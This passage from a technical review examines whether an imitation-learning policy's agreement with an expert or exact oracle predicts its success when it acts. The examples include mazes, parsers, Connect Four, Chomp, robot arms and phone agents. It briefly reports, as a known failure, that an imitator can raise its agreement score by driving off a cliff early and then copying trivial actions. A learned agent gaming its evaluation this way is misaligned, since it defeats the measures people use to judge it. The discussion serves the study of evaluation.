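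A better learner could have avoided this particular mistake. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some environments no learner can avoid such mistakes if its policy has to be smooth and deterministic. The policy's error in rollouts can be larger than its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in H, even though disturbances die away both without control and under the expert's control.

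Their proof uses two environments, each with its own expert. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which environment the learner is in, and following either expert in the wrong environment would destabilise it. Doing nothing would be safe in both environments but a poor imitation of either expert. In their simulation of such an environment, doing nothing and acting at random had larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

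The result has exceptions. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path; in the example above, larger deviations would have made the mistake in the imitator's rule obvious. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, treat stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. They prove that carrying out several predicted actions in a row prevents exponential growth in error if the environment is stable without control. If it isn't, adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations can help. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, report that the error from rounding actions to a fixed set of values grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy is suitably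 smooth.

These theorems describe the worst case, which may be rare in practice. In the robot experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors strongly affected how many actions a policy should carry out in a row only when it was trained on the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations.

### Networks with 39% and 98% agreement

The corridor is an invented, extreme example, but real networks have come close to both of its policies. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) asked two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write the weights of small neural networks as plain numbers. The networks did not learn by imitation, but Gross graded them as one would grade an imitator. The model checker Storm computed all the optimal actions in every state where the outcome was still open,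 and "accuracy" was the set agreement over these states, weighted equally.

In one task, a taxi on a 5×5 grid has to complete two jobs. Its tank holds 10 units of fuel and almost every action uses one unit, so it has to refuel at least twice. The model has 8,560 states. Two of the three networks that DeepSeek wrote for this task chose an optimal action in only 39% of the tested states, but both completed the two jobs with probability 1.

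By the performance difference lemma, a policy that loses nothing has no regret in any state it visits, so these two networks act optimally along their own paths. Each of their mistakes is either in a state they never reach, like the mistakes of policy B, or has no effect. A mistake can have no effect because a network sometimes selects an action that is unavailable in the current state. Gross counts this as an error, but when the policy runs, the software replaces the action with the first available one in alphabetical order, which may be optimal.

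The opposite happened when Gross added a safety requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, DeepSeek's first network met the requirement with probability 1, although its accuracy was 37.9%. Gross then showed DeepSeek states in which the network chose wrongly, together with the optimal actions, and asked it to correct the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, that probability returned to 1.

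Storm had computed the optimal actions for this exact requirement, so the oracle did not cause the failure. However, the repair treated all states alike, and changing a weight to correct one state can alter the network's action in others. An accuracy of 98.4% leaves up to about 110 errors in a model of this size, and a single error on the taxi's route is enough to make the policy fail.

This happened in one of six runs, so such a reversal is possible, but we can't tell how common it is. Low accuracy was not harmless in general, either. Gross tested the six networks written for two jobs (three from each language model) on a version of the task with three jobs. Four networks completed all three jobs with probability 1, and two networks did so with probability 0. Those two failed because of their choices in states where two jobs are already done. The original task ends at that point, so these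 choices had no effect on success there.

### Moves that are optimal one at a time

A policy can agree with the oracle 100% of the time and still fail if the oracle's values don't penalize delay. If the only objective in the corridor is to reach the goal eventually, going left in cell 50 counts as optimal, as every action in G did in the slippery maze. Policy A then has zero regret in every cell but never reaches the goal.

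All objectives of this kind have this problem. Model-checking researchers call a set of states an *end component* if a policy can stay inside it forever and move from any of its states to any other. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that all states in an end component have the same maximum probability of reaching the goal. Any action that is certain to keep the walker inside therefore counts as optimal.

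The performance difference lemma does not apply here because it assumes a finite number of steps. In an endless run, a policy can always remain able to reach the goal without ever reaching it. Simple remedies include a small penalty per move, a time limit, and a rule that an action counts as optimal only if it belongs to a plan that reaches the goal.

The taxi's accuracy scores have the same weakness because their labels are based on the probability of eventually finishing. A result of 0 could therefore mean that the repaired network made a fatal mistake, or that it drove in circles through the petrol station while each move counted as optimal.

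### Exact checking and sampling

Gross found the broken network by computing its probability of success, which does not depend on an agreement rate. The software starts in the initial state, asks the network for its action, and adds every state to which that action can lead. It does the same for each new state until there are no more to add. The result is a *Markov chain*, in which the policy has made all the choices and only chance remains. If p(s) is the probability of success from state s, then p is 1 at the goal, 0 wherever the chain can no longer reach it, and otherwise

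p(s) = Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) · p(s′)

Storm solves these equations for all states at once, up to a small numerical error. On the 100-step route where any error causes failure, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.99 one step before it, 0.99² two steps before it, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%, at the start.

A sample of 1,000 rollouts would estimate the same probability, 36.6%, to within about three percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes. An exact check matters most for rare failures, because it includes every reachable state, however unlikely. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 rollouts will show no failure.

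Probabilistic model checking can also compare a policy with the best possible result for a different objective. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a 2026 tutorial, uses a game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A policy that is optimal for winning the game has a 77.3% probability of picking all the cherries in time, while the best policy for picking cherries has a 91.2% probability.

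Exact checking requires a complete model of the environment that is small enough to explore. The largest model in Gross's experiments has 16,496 states. Each result applies only to the model checked and its starting state. Simulation works for much larger and more complicated systems. However, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out that conclusions from simulation depend on how well the sampled conditions cover those in which the policy will operate.

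Some approaches fall in between. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) leaves out continuations below a probability threshold, checks the remaining model exactly, and bounds the resulting error.

When an exact check is possible, it can also link failures to individual actions. The same Markov chain gives the expected number of visits to each state within a time limit. Multiplying a state's expected visits at each step by the regret at that step shows how much of the lost reward comes from that state. For policy A, all 101 points of lost reward come from cell 50.

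## What changes when the oracle also supplies training labels?

An oracle that can find an imitator's mistakes can also help correct them by labelling the states where the imitator goes wrong. Training on these labels can greatly improve a policy, but it also makes the policy's agreement with the same oracle harder to interpret.

### Labelling the states the imitator reaches

The best-known way to collect such labels is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

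1. Train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the new state-action pairs to all the earlier ones, and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and keep the imitator that does best in validation runs.

Suppose a demonstrator in the nine-cell maze walks from G through D, E and B to C. The clone copies this route, but in cells without a label it walks into the outer edge. If we start it in H, it stays there until time runs out, and the oracle then labels H. Going up and going right are both optimal there. If the label is "up", the retrained clone moves to E and follows the copied route from there. If the label is "right", it moves to I, which has no label, and a round later it gets stuck in F, so it needs three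 rounds of labelling instead of one.

To speed this up, the expert can make some of the moves during data collection. A single run might then pass through H, I and F and provide labels for all three. The expert's share of the moves has to shrink from round to round, because the imitator will eventually act alone.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. A clone trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck in front of an obstacle. The planner always jumps from some distance away, so its runs contained no examples of getting past an obstacle from close up, and adding more of them did not help. DAgger's imitators also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labeled those situations and the imitators learned to get out of them. In a racing game, extra laps by a human expert did not help the clone either,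 but after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's driver no longer fell off the track.

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) reports a similar improvement in simulated air hockey. The expert is a reinforcement-learning agent that is very good but not an exact oracle. An imitator trained only on the expert's episodes saved 67.1% of shots. After one round in which the expert labelled states that imitators had reached, an imitator of the same design saved 98.7%. The second imitator also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new states. But more demonstrations made no difference in the two video games, which suggests that the new states mattered more than the amount of data.

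DAgger assumes that the expert can give good answers in states it would never reach on its own, and that a single imitator can fit the labels from all rounds. Where one mistake is fatal, labels for the states after it come too late to help. The additional labels come only from the training environments, which may be why DAgger solved so few of Labyrinth's test mazes.

### Labels that stay valid after a mistake

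Sentence parsing gives an early example of an oracle that is reliable only on the expert's path. A *dependency parser* links each word to the word it depends on. In "He wrote her a letter", both "her" and "letter" depend on "wrote". The parser reads from left to right and keeps some of the words on a stack. At each step it can put the next word on the stack, remove the top word, or link the top word and the next word in either direction.

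Parsers traditionally learned from a *static oracle*, a set of rules that produces one correct sequence of actions for each sentence. Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, show what can happen when the parser departs from that sequence. In their example, "her", "letter" and the full stop should all be linked to "wrote", but the parser puts "her" on the stack without linking it, which makes the correct link impossible. If it follows the static oracle from there, it also fails to link "letter" and the full stop to "wrote", so three links are missing. It would do better to link "her" to "letter". That link is wrong, but it takes "her" off the stack, so the parser can then link "letter" and the full stop correctly, and only one link is missing.

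Goldberg and Nivre's *dynamic oracle* finds this continuation because it works in every state the parser can reach. It gives each action a cost:

cost = fewest missing links possible after the action − fewest possible before it

This is the action regret, measured in links, and the actions with zero regret form the optimal action set. In the example, the first mistake and two of the static oracle's later actions each have a regret of 1, which accounts for all three missing links.

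In *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, Goldberg and Nivre (2013) let the parser mostly follow its own choices during training, and the program corrected it only when an action made the best parse still reachable worse. They describe this as an approximation of DAgger. Across ten languages, the share of words with the right link and the right type of link rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with the static oracle. Accepting every optimal action without visiting states after mistakes raised it by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from practising recovery. Results for Hungarian and Turkish hardly changed, and it remains unclear why. Goldberg and Nivre also point out that the finished parser is as fast as before, which is an advantage over other remedies.

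### Labels that include the cost of mistakes

DAgger usually uses 0/1 labels, which mark an action as right or wrong but don't show how bad a wrong action is. This matters when an imitator cannot avoid all mistakes. Suppose two situations on a mountain road produce the same camera image. In nine out of ten cases, the best action is to steer right, and steering left loses 1 point. In the tenth, the best action is to steer left, and steering right loses 100 points because the car goes over a cliff.

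| The imitator always steers | Agreement rate | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| right | 90% | 10 |
| left | 10% | 0.9 |

Training on 0/1 labels favours steering right, and so would an evaluator who looked only at the agreement rate.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how an imitator can increase its agreement with the expert by driving off a cliff early. After the fall, the expert would keep the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. This can also distort an evaluation that measures agreement on the imitator's own states. If the imitator makes one fatal mistake and then matches the expert on 99 trivial decisions, its agreement rate is 99%.

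The AggreVaTe algorithm lets the imitator act until a randomly chosen moment, tries one action, and has the expert finish the run. The label is the total cost from that action onwards, and the next imitator learns to choose actions with low costs. An oracle that returns Q* can provide the costs of all actions at once, without these runs.

The labels are still based on the expert taking over after the action. Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with a choice between a short, narrow road along a cliff and a longer, safe one. The expert does better on the short road, so the labels favour it even if no available imitator can drive it without falling.

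0/1 labels are adequate when all mistakes are about equally bad. In *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the task is to find a robot's shortest free path while checking as few connections for obstacles as possible. The oracle knows in advance which connections are blocked. Computing its action values slowed training considerably, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used only the action it chose. This lost little, because a wrong choice wastes at most one check. Labels that show how bad each mistake is don't guarantee better results, either. In preliminary tests by Goldberg and Nivre, such labels improved one family of learning algorithms, but a simpler algorithm that didn't use them still did better.

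### When the expert's answers are noisy

Foster and colleagues show that no method, including those that can query the expert, beats plain behaviour cloning in the worst case when the expert is noise-free and the candidate policies include the expert's own policy. But Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations may have to grow exponentially with the horizon when the expert sometimes acts at random and the goal is to learn what it would do without the noise. Polynomial growth is enough if the expert labels the states the learner reaches.

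For example, suppose a route has 50 moves, any wrong move leads off it for good, and the expert errs 10% of the time. Only about one demonstration in 190 stays on the route to the end (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%), so the last states on the route are very rare in the data. A learner that already handles the first 40 moves can go to the 41st state and ask the expert for the next move. The answer is wrong 10% of the time, but if the learner asks on five separate visits, the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time.

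This works only if the errors are independent and the right action remains the most likely label. If an engine misjudges a position the same way every time, its label will be wrong on every visit.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea with *on-policy distillation*, in which a language model writes an answer and a teacher model provides feedback on each token. In one task, small models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the intermediate steps. When the teacher made no errors, the models trained by cloning learned fastest. The researchers then gave the teacher a 20% chance of an error at each token and made everything after its first error random. With this teacher, the models trained by cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions.

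Standard on-policy distillation also failed, however. The version that reached perfect accuracy had the learner write its most probable token at every step instead of sampling. This probably helped because sampling led to errors, after which the teacher's feedback was useless. Getting labels for the learner's own states is therefore not always enough, because how the learner chooses its actions while collecting those labels also matters.

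The second experiment used school mathematics problems and a learner smaller than its teacher. All the on-policy methods beat cloning even with the cleaner teacher, which solved about 60% of the problems. With a teacher so noisy that it solved none, only one variant of the new method learned anything useful.

An exact oracle has no such noise. The reasons to query it on the imitator's own states are the other two problems, that demonstrations may omit important states and that the imitator may be unable to copy the expert exactly.

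### Connect Four and Chomp with an oracle in training

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues reported what happens when an agent that learns by playing against itself also receives oracle labels. Their standard agent follows the AlphaZero design. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on the suggestions by looking ahead, and the network learns to predict both the search's preferred moves and the result of the game. A second agent had an additional term in its loss:

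total loss = policy loss + value loss + λ · oracle loss

The oracle loss, weighted by λ, is the log loss against a target that divides almost all the probability equally among the oracle's optimal moves. The oracle labelled positions from the agent's own games, much as in DAgger. Nothing else about the training changed.

Kong and colleagues trained each agent three times per game. They then graded 60 complete games and a small set of positions reached by random moves.

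| Game | Agent | Match rate in full games | Flawless games | Random positions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | with oracle loss | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | with oracle loss | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
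| Chomp, 10×11 | with oracle loss | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

In Connect Four, the oracle loss increased the average number of moves before the first mistake from 0.9 to 5.3, but every game still contained a mistake. This may be partly because the value loss still depends on the results of the agent's own games. In the test games, a player whose position the solver rated as lost still won 14% of the time with the standard agent and 17% with the oracle loss, because the opponent also made mistakes. If the training games were similar, the network learned to rate some lost positions as won, and the oracle loss did not correct this.

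The improvement in Chomp was much larger. Kong and colleagues suggest that its labels are easier to learn from, since any winning move counts and a good move often removes a large part of the board. The standard agent struggled only on rectangular boards. In the sample games on square boards, it found a winning move whenever one existed. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Rectangular boards have no such shortcut, and showing the network the last three board positions instead of one did not help.

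On the 10×11 board, the agent with the oracle loss made no mistakes in complete games but missed 6 of the 35 random positions. The first player starts in a winning position, and this agent never gave up the advantage, so the second player faced only lost positions, which have no labels in Chomp. All 793 graded moves were therefore the first player's, in positions that arise only if that player has made no mistake so far. Kong and colleagues think the agent may be brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches.

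The 9×10 results show the opposite pattern. The agent chose an optimal move in all 34 random positions but played only 34 of 60 games flawlessly. This may be luck, since an agent that finds an optimal move 94.8% of the time, as this one did in full games, has a 16% chance of getting all 34 right. Likewise, 29 out of 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 92%, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

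### Grading with the oracle that supplied the labels

In each of these experiments, the same oracle provided both the training labels and the grades. The oracles are exact and the grading accepts every optimal move, so the agents did play more of the moves the oracles rate best. But training directly for agreement can improve agreement more than the quality of play.

The two Connect Four games that Kong and colleagues print move by move illustrate this. By the solver's standard, which rewards speed, the agent with the oracle loss made three mistakes and the standard agent made the eight counted earlier. If only the outcome counts, the agent with the oracle loss still made three, but the standard agent made five. Two games are weak evidence, but regrading all 120 Connect Four games by outcome alone would show how much of the higher match rate came from learning the solver's speed criterion.

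Tie-breaking can have a similar effect when the oracle returns only one action. On the open 5×5 grid, an oracle that always prefers down to right will train an imitator to do the same. That imitator will then score higher on single-label agreement than an equally good one that goes right first.

When the same oracle labels the training data and grades the policy, errors they share are harder to detect. Suppose every position has a single best move and an engine picks the wrong move in 5% of positions. Graded against the engine, a perfect imitator of it scores 100%, while a player that always finds the best move scores 95%. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a policy can outperform an approximate oracle like theirs. Grading with the same oracle would count such improvements as mistakes.

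States that occur in both training and testing also raise the score. A 10×11 Chomp board has only about 350,000 possible positions. Kong and colleagues trained each agent on 7,000 games, which contained about 180,000 positions, counting repeats, if they were as long as the test games. All complete games start from the same position, too. The agent may therefore have memorized many of the right moves. That is fine if the agent only needs to play on this board, but its flawless games are weak evidence that it learned a rule that works elsewhere.

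The best protection against overlap between training and test data is to test in new environments. For mazes, this means keeping whole mazes out of training, since neighbouring cells of the same maze have much the same solution. In a game with a fixed starting position, an evaluator can report agreement separately for positions with and without training labels. In Connect Four, the mirror image of a labelled position should also count as labelled.

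DAgger also needs separate data for choosing the best imitator and for grading it. If 20 imitators each succeed 80% of the time and we test each in 50 runs, the best of them will score about 90% by luck. Fan and Obst avoided this by keeping 225 test shots unused until they had finished all their models and fixed the analysis.

Set-valued grading removes the advantage a policy gains from sharing the oracle's tie-breaking, but an evaluator also needs a measure that training did not target. Without one, the evaluator could miss a failure like that of the taxi network, which became more accurate but unsafe after Gross had it repaired with oracle labels. If the labels reward speed, the evaluator can grade by win, draw and loss, or have the agent play a perfect opponent.

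A second solver can reveal errors in the first if it shares neither its code nor its approximations. For a chess policy trained on engine labels, an endgame tablebase can check those labels in positions with few pieces. Two exact solvers with the same objective should give identical grades, so adding a second does not help if the training and test states overlap or the objective is questionable.

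## Does agreement on recorded states predict success when the policy acts?

Most research on this question uses a weaker reference than an exact oracle. Studies of robots and software agents compare a policy's actions with a demonstrator's, and chess studies mostly use the moves of an engine such as Stockfish. An exact oracle would remove some of the mismatches between agreement and success that these studies report, because its labels are correct and it can accept every optimal action. Others would remain, because recorded states may leave out the situations in which the policy fails, and an average over states gives a decisive action no more weight than a trivial one.

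### A robot arm that does not start

Simon Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (October 2026) compares offline scores with success on a real robot arm. The arm must pick up a green ball from among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control, kept 25 for testing, and trained policies on 12 to 200 of the rest. The policies came from four families, ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, which differ in network design and training method. A policy's *action error* is the average difference between the joint positions it predicts and those the demonstrator chose in the 25 test demonstrations. Cowling measured this error for 82 trained networks and compared it with the results of 930 rollouts.

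Within each family, networks with a lower error tended to succeed more often. The table shows rank correlations, which are −1 if a lower error always goes with more success and 0 if the two are unrelated. "Trimmed" means Cowling removed the idle time before the demonstrator's first movement.

| Policy | Error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among networks with the same demonstrations |
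|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The middle column comes from simulations in which a network's chance of success depends only on how many demonstrations it learned from. Its correlations are close to the measured ones. More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, but the error did not help predict success once the number of demonstrations was known. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, no correlation differs reliably from zero. But most networks had only ten rollouts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

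Across families, policies with lower errors tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the table's five rows was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. With only five entries, a positive correlation this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only fair pair, because both were scored over 50 steps. Their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

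Most of that gap arises because SmolVLA often never moved the arm. This happened in 47% of its rollouts and in 96% of rollouts with Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed data, but never with ACT or π0.5. The test demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator moved in every one. The recorded states most similar to a stalled rollout are the idle moments at the start, where the recorded action is to hold still, so a policy that never moves gets them right. When Cowling trimmed those moments from the training data, Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, although its error on the test demonstrations, which were also trimmed, looked slightly worse.

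The room was also dimmer during the rollouts than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, up from 2. Test demonstrations recorded under the same conditions as the training data don't reveal this kind of effect.

Once SmolVLA's arm started, lower error went with more success (a correlation of −0.81), but error had almost no relation to whether the arm started (−0.18). Cowling concludes that the error is informative where this failure to start is absent. That is plausible, but the −0.81 has not had the check shown in the middle column of the table. Error correlates almost perfectly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations in this study, so the −0.81 may again mostly reflect the amount of data.

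Grading against an exact oracle would have exposed the problem if the graded states had included the resting position and the objective had penalized waiting, but not if they had included only states in which the demonstrator was already moving. Cowling proposes a similar test without an oracle, which is to show the policy the opening images of each demonstration and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. It makes sense to grade the starting states separately for any policy, because a policy that fails there fails every time.

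The study also warns against judging policies by their training loss instead of the error of their actions. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise that the training program has added to demonstrations, and their loss measures their error in removing it. On the test demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have meant keeping the first saved network, from a tenth of the way through training, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

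### Fifty policies in a simulated kitchen

The relationship looks much stronger in *WorldToken*, which trained 50 policies of a single design for 23 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The policies cover five network sizes and five amounts of data, from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task, with two training runs for each combination. Across all 50, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.98. Each of the 40 increases in data from one amount to the next lowered the error and raised the success rate.

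Much of this could be the effect Cowling found, in which more data improves both error and success rate. But *WorldToken* also compared networks of 44 million and 219 million parameters trained on the same data. The larger network had a lower error and a higher success rate in all ten comparisons, which the amount of data cannot explain. The two studies are compatible, because Cowling's networks with the same demonstrations differed mainly in their random starting point. For SmolVLA, their errors were within about 1% of each other, which left hardly any difference that could have predicted success.

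Small differences in error did not reliably predict success in RoboCasa either. When the policies received a history of ten time steps instead of five, the average error fell from 0.138 to 0.132, but the success rate also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. With 2,900 demonstrations per task, networks of 649 million parameters had a lower error than networks of 85 million (0.084 against 0.091) but succeeded slightly less often (58.3% against 59.5%). Repeated tests of the same network typically differed by 1.4 percentage points and sometimes by 4, so either drop in success may be noise.

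There may also be a real limit to what more demonstrations can teach. A program generated RoboCasa's demonstrations by varying 50 human ones per task. *WorldToken* suggests that adding more of these generated demonstrations makes a network better at reproducing the same behaviour but doesn't show it how to recover from its own mistakes. In that case, the action error keeps falling because the test demonstrations come from the same source.

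### Policies that copy the previous action

A policy can also match recorded actions for the wrong reason. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking almost always occur together in recordings, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions well. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so a policy that follows this rule never starts braking. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this *causal confusion*, where the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

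"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (de Haan et al., 2019) describes experiments in which imitators were also shown the expert's previous action in MountainCar, Hopper and several Atari games. These imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly but earned much less reward than imitators without the extra information. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in policies that see several past observations. Such a policy, which they call a "copycat" agent, can infer the previous action from how the scene changed and then repeat it. To prevent this, they train the network to discard information that reveals only the previous action.

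The open 5×5 grid shows how a policy can agree with the expert in most recorded states and still fail when it acts. The expert goes down four times and then right four times. A policy that starts by going down and then always repeats the previous action is right in six of the remaining seven states, or 86%. Its only mistake is going down again in the corner. On the recorded path, the next state follows the expert's move to the right, so repeating the previous action is correct again. In a rollout, the previous action is the policy's own, so it keeps trying to move down at the bottom edge until time runs out. On a 20×20 grid with the same kind of path, it would agree with the expert in 97% of states and still fail.

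An exact oracle would give the same 86% and 97%, since the policy chooses optimal actions in those states. Grading only the steps at which the expert changes direction reveals the failure, because the policy scores zero on them. In tasks where the right action rarely changes, such as driving on a straight road, almost all the steps counted in the overall agreement rate are ones where copying works.

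The arm that stayed at rest may be a case of this. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found that cloned driving policies often failed to set off again after stopping, because a stopped car in the training data usually stays stopped for a while. They called this the *inertia problem*, and Cowling notes that the arm's failure has the same form. Trimming removed the examples in which an arm at rest stays at rest, so its success fits this explanation.

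### When one action decides the run

Success can also depend on a few actions that hardly affect an average. In another test in *WorldToken*, a simulated robot sorts three blocks by swapping them and presses a button after each swap. One policy arranged the blocks correctly in 99 of 100 runs but succeeded in only 13. In the other 86 of those 99 runs, it did not push the button down the required 5 millimetres. In the median case, the button moved about half a millimetre.

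A second policy, whose training favoured pressing slightly deeper, succeeded in 95 of the same 100 starting positions. The two policies also differed in code version, so the change in training may not account for the whole gain. A few millimetres of movement separated most of the failures from success, in runs that can last thousands of time steps.

The same arithmetic applies when people use action distances to check demonstrations. A recording with 149 correct actions and one wrong one at the moment of grasping matches a good recording in 99.3% of steps. Averaging the distance over all steps will therefore rarely identify the recording as defective, and an imitator may learn the bad grasp.

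*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) found that action error predicts success better when measured only in the parts of a demonstration that are critical to the task. Someone has to decide which parts those are, unless an oracle returns values, because each action's regret then measures how much value it loses. Failing to press the button has a large regret if the run is about to end and a small one if there is time to press again.

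### Several right actions on one screen

Software agents operate phones and websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. Tests of these agents often show them screenshots from a recorded session and count how often they choose the recorded action. But a person can start a search by tapping the search button or by pressing Enter, and the recording contains only one of these. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, prove a theorem about when such a score predicts success:

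probability of success ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the offline score, the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action on a recorded screen. The other two quantities are usually unknown:

- η is the average probability that the agent takes a valid action that the demonstrator did not take.
- C, the *occupancy mismatch*, compares the states the agent visits with the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between the probability that the agent is in a state at that step and the share of that state in the recordings.

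The proof assumes that a failed run contains at least one invalid action. The probability of failure is then at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each step. On recorded screens, that probability averages 1 − M − η. On the screens the agent reaches, the average is at most C times as high, and adding up H steps gives the formula.

Suppose a task takes ten steps on ten different screens. The agent takes the demonstrated action 80% of the time and another valid action, leading to the same next screen, 19.9% of the time. The first screen makes up a tenth of the recording, but every run is certain to begin there, so C is 10 even though the agent visits exactly the recorded screens. The theorem guarantees success in at least 1 − 10 · 10 · 0.001 = 90% of runs. If we ignored the valid alternatives, the result would be 1 − 10 · 10 · 0.2 = −19, which guarantees nothing. (The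 bound is also cautious. If we averaged the agent's visits over all ten steps before comparing them with the recording, C would be 1 and the guarantee 99%.)

With an exact oracle, η is no longer a problem, because M + η is the agreement rate with the set of valid actions, but C remains unknown. The theorem also requires that the agent never reach a screen missing from the recordings. This is unrealistic on a real phone, where a valid alternative action may lead to a new screen. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why offline scores fail than for guaranteeing success. Its first assumption also excludes failures in which each action is acceptable by itself but the agent goes round in circles.

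Yang and colleagues tested the idea on agents that first imitated demonstrations and then learned from a reward for matching the demonstrated action. Some versions also had a penalty for moving far from the imitation-trained policy, which should limit both C and η. Across saved networks, the correlation between the offline score and success on live phone apps was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without. The reported significance levels imply about 14 networks in each group, too few to be sure that the two correlations really differ.

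Their results also include three agents, built on the same base model, that learned by imitation alone:

| Training | Recorded phone steps matched | Live phone tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Added examples without written reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Also gave actions more weight in the loss | 44.5% | 13.0% |

The three agents look equally good on recorded steps, but the third solved more than twice as many live tasks as the first. The percentages fit a test of 115 tasks, which would mean the agents solved about 6, 13 and 15, so some of the difference may be luck. Wrong labels can further weaken the relationship between agreement on recorded steps and live success. Yang and colleagues report that about 20% of the original recorded phone data had errors in the type or position of the action, which they corrected before testing.

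### Giving the agent its own history

Offline scores can also be too low because the agent is given the demonstrator's history instead of its own. On the fifth screen of a recorded task, a normal offline test gives the agent a summary of the demonstrator's first four actions, whereas in real use the agent would have its own actions and reasoning to build on. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *semi-online evaluation* as a compromise. The screens always come from the recording, but the history contains the agent's own version of each earlier step, including its reasoning, if its action matched the recording, and the demonstrator's version if it didn't.

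All eight models scored higher this way, by between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points. In a separate experiment with one model, accuracy rose steadily as more of the history came from the model itself, and recent steps mattered most. Across six models, the semi-online score also correlated better with success on live phone apps than the ordinary offline score. Qu and colleagues present the semi-online score as an approximation that does not replace live tests. That seems right, because the agent never has to continue from its own mistake. For a policy that looks only at the current state, such as a walker in a maze, the two scores are identical.

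An agent that writes out its reasoning can also score too low when it gets a single offline attempt. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning before acting made several models less accurate when they had one attempt per step. With eight attempts, the models were more accurate with reasoning because it led them to try a wider range of actions. In *GUI-Libra*, the third agent in the table matched more steps of recorded web tasks without reasoning (37.1% against 32.0%) but solved fewer live phone tasks (8.7% against 13.0%). The recorded and live tasks were different, and the second gap is only five tasks. Still, both results suggest caution about dropping an agent's reasoning because of an offline score.

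### Good moves, solved puzzles and won games

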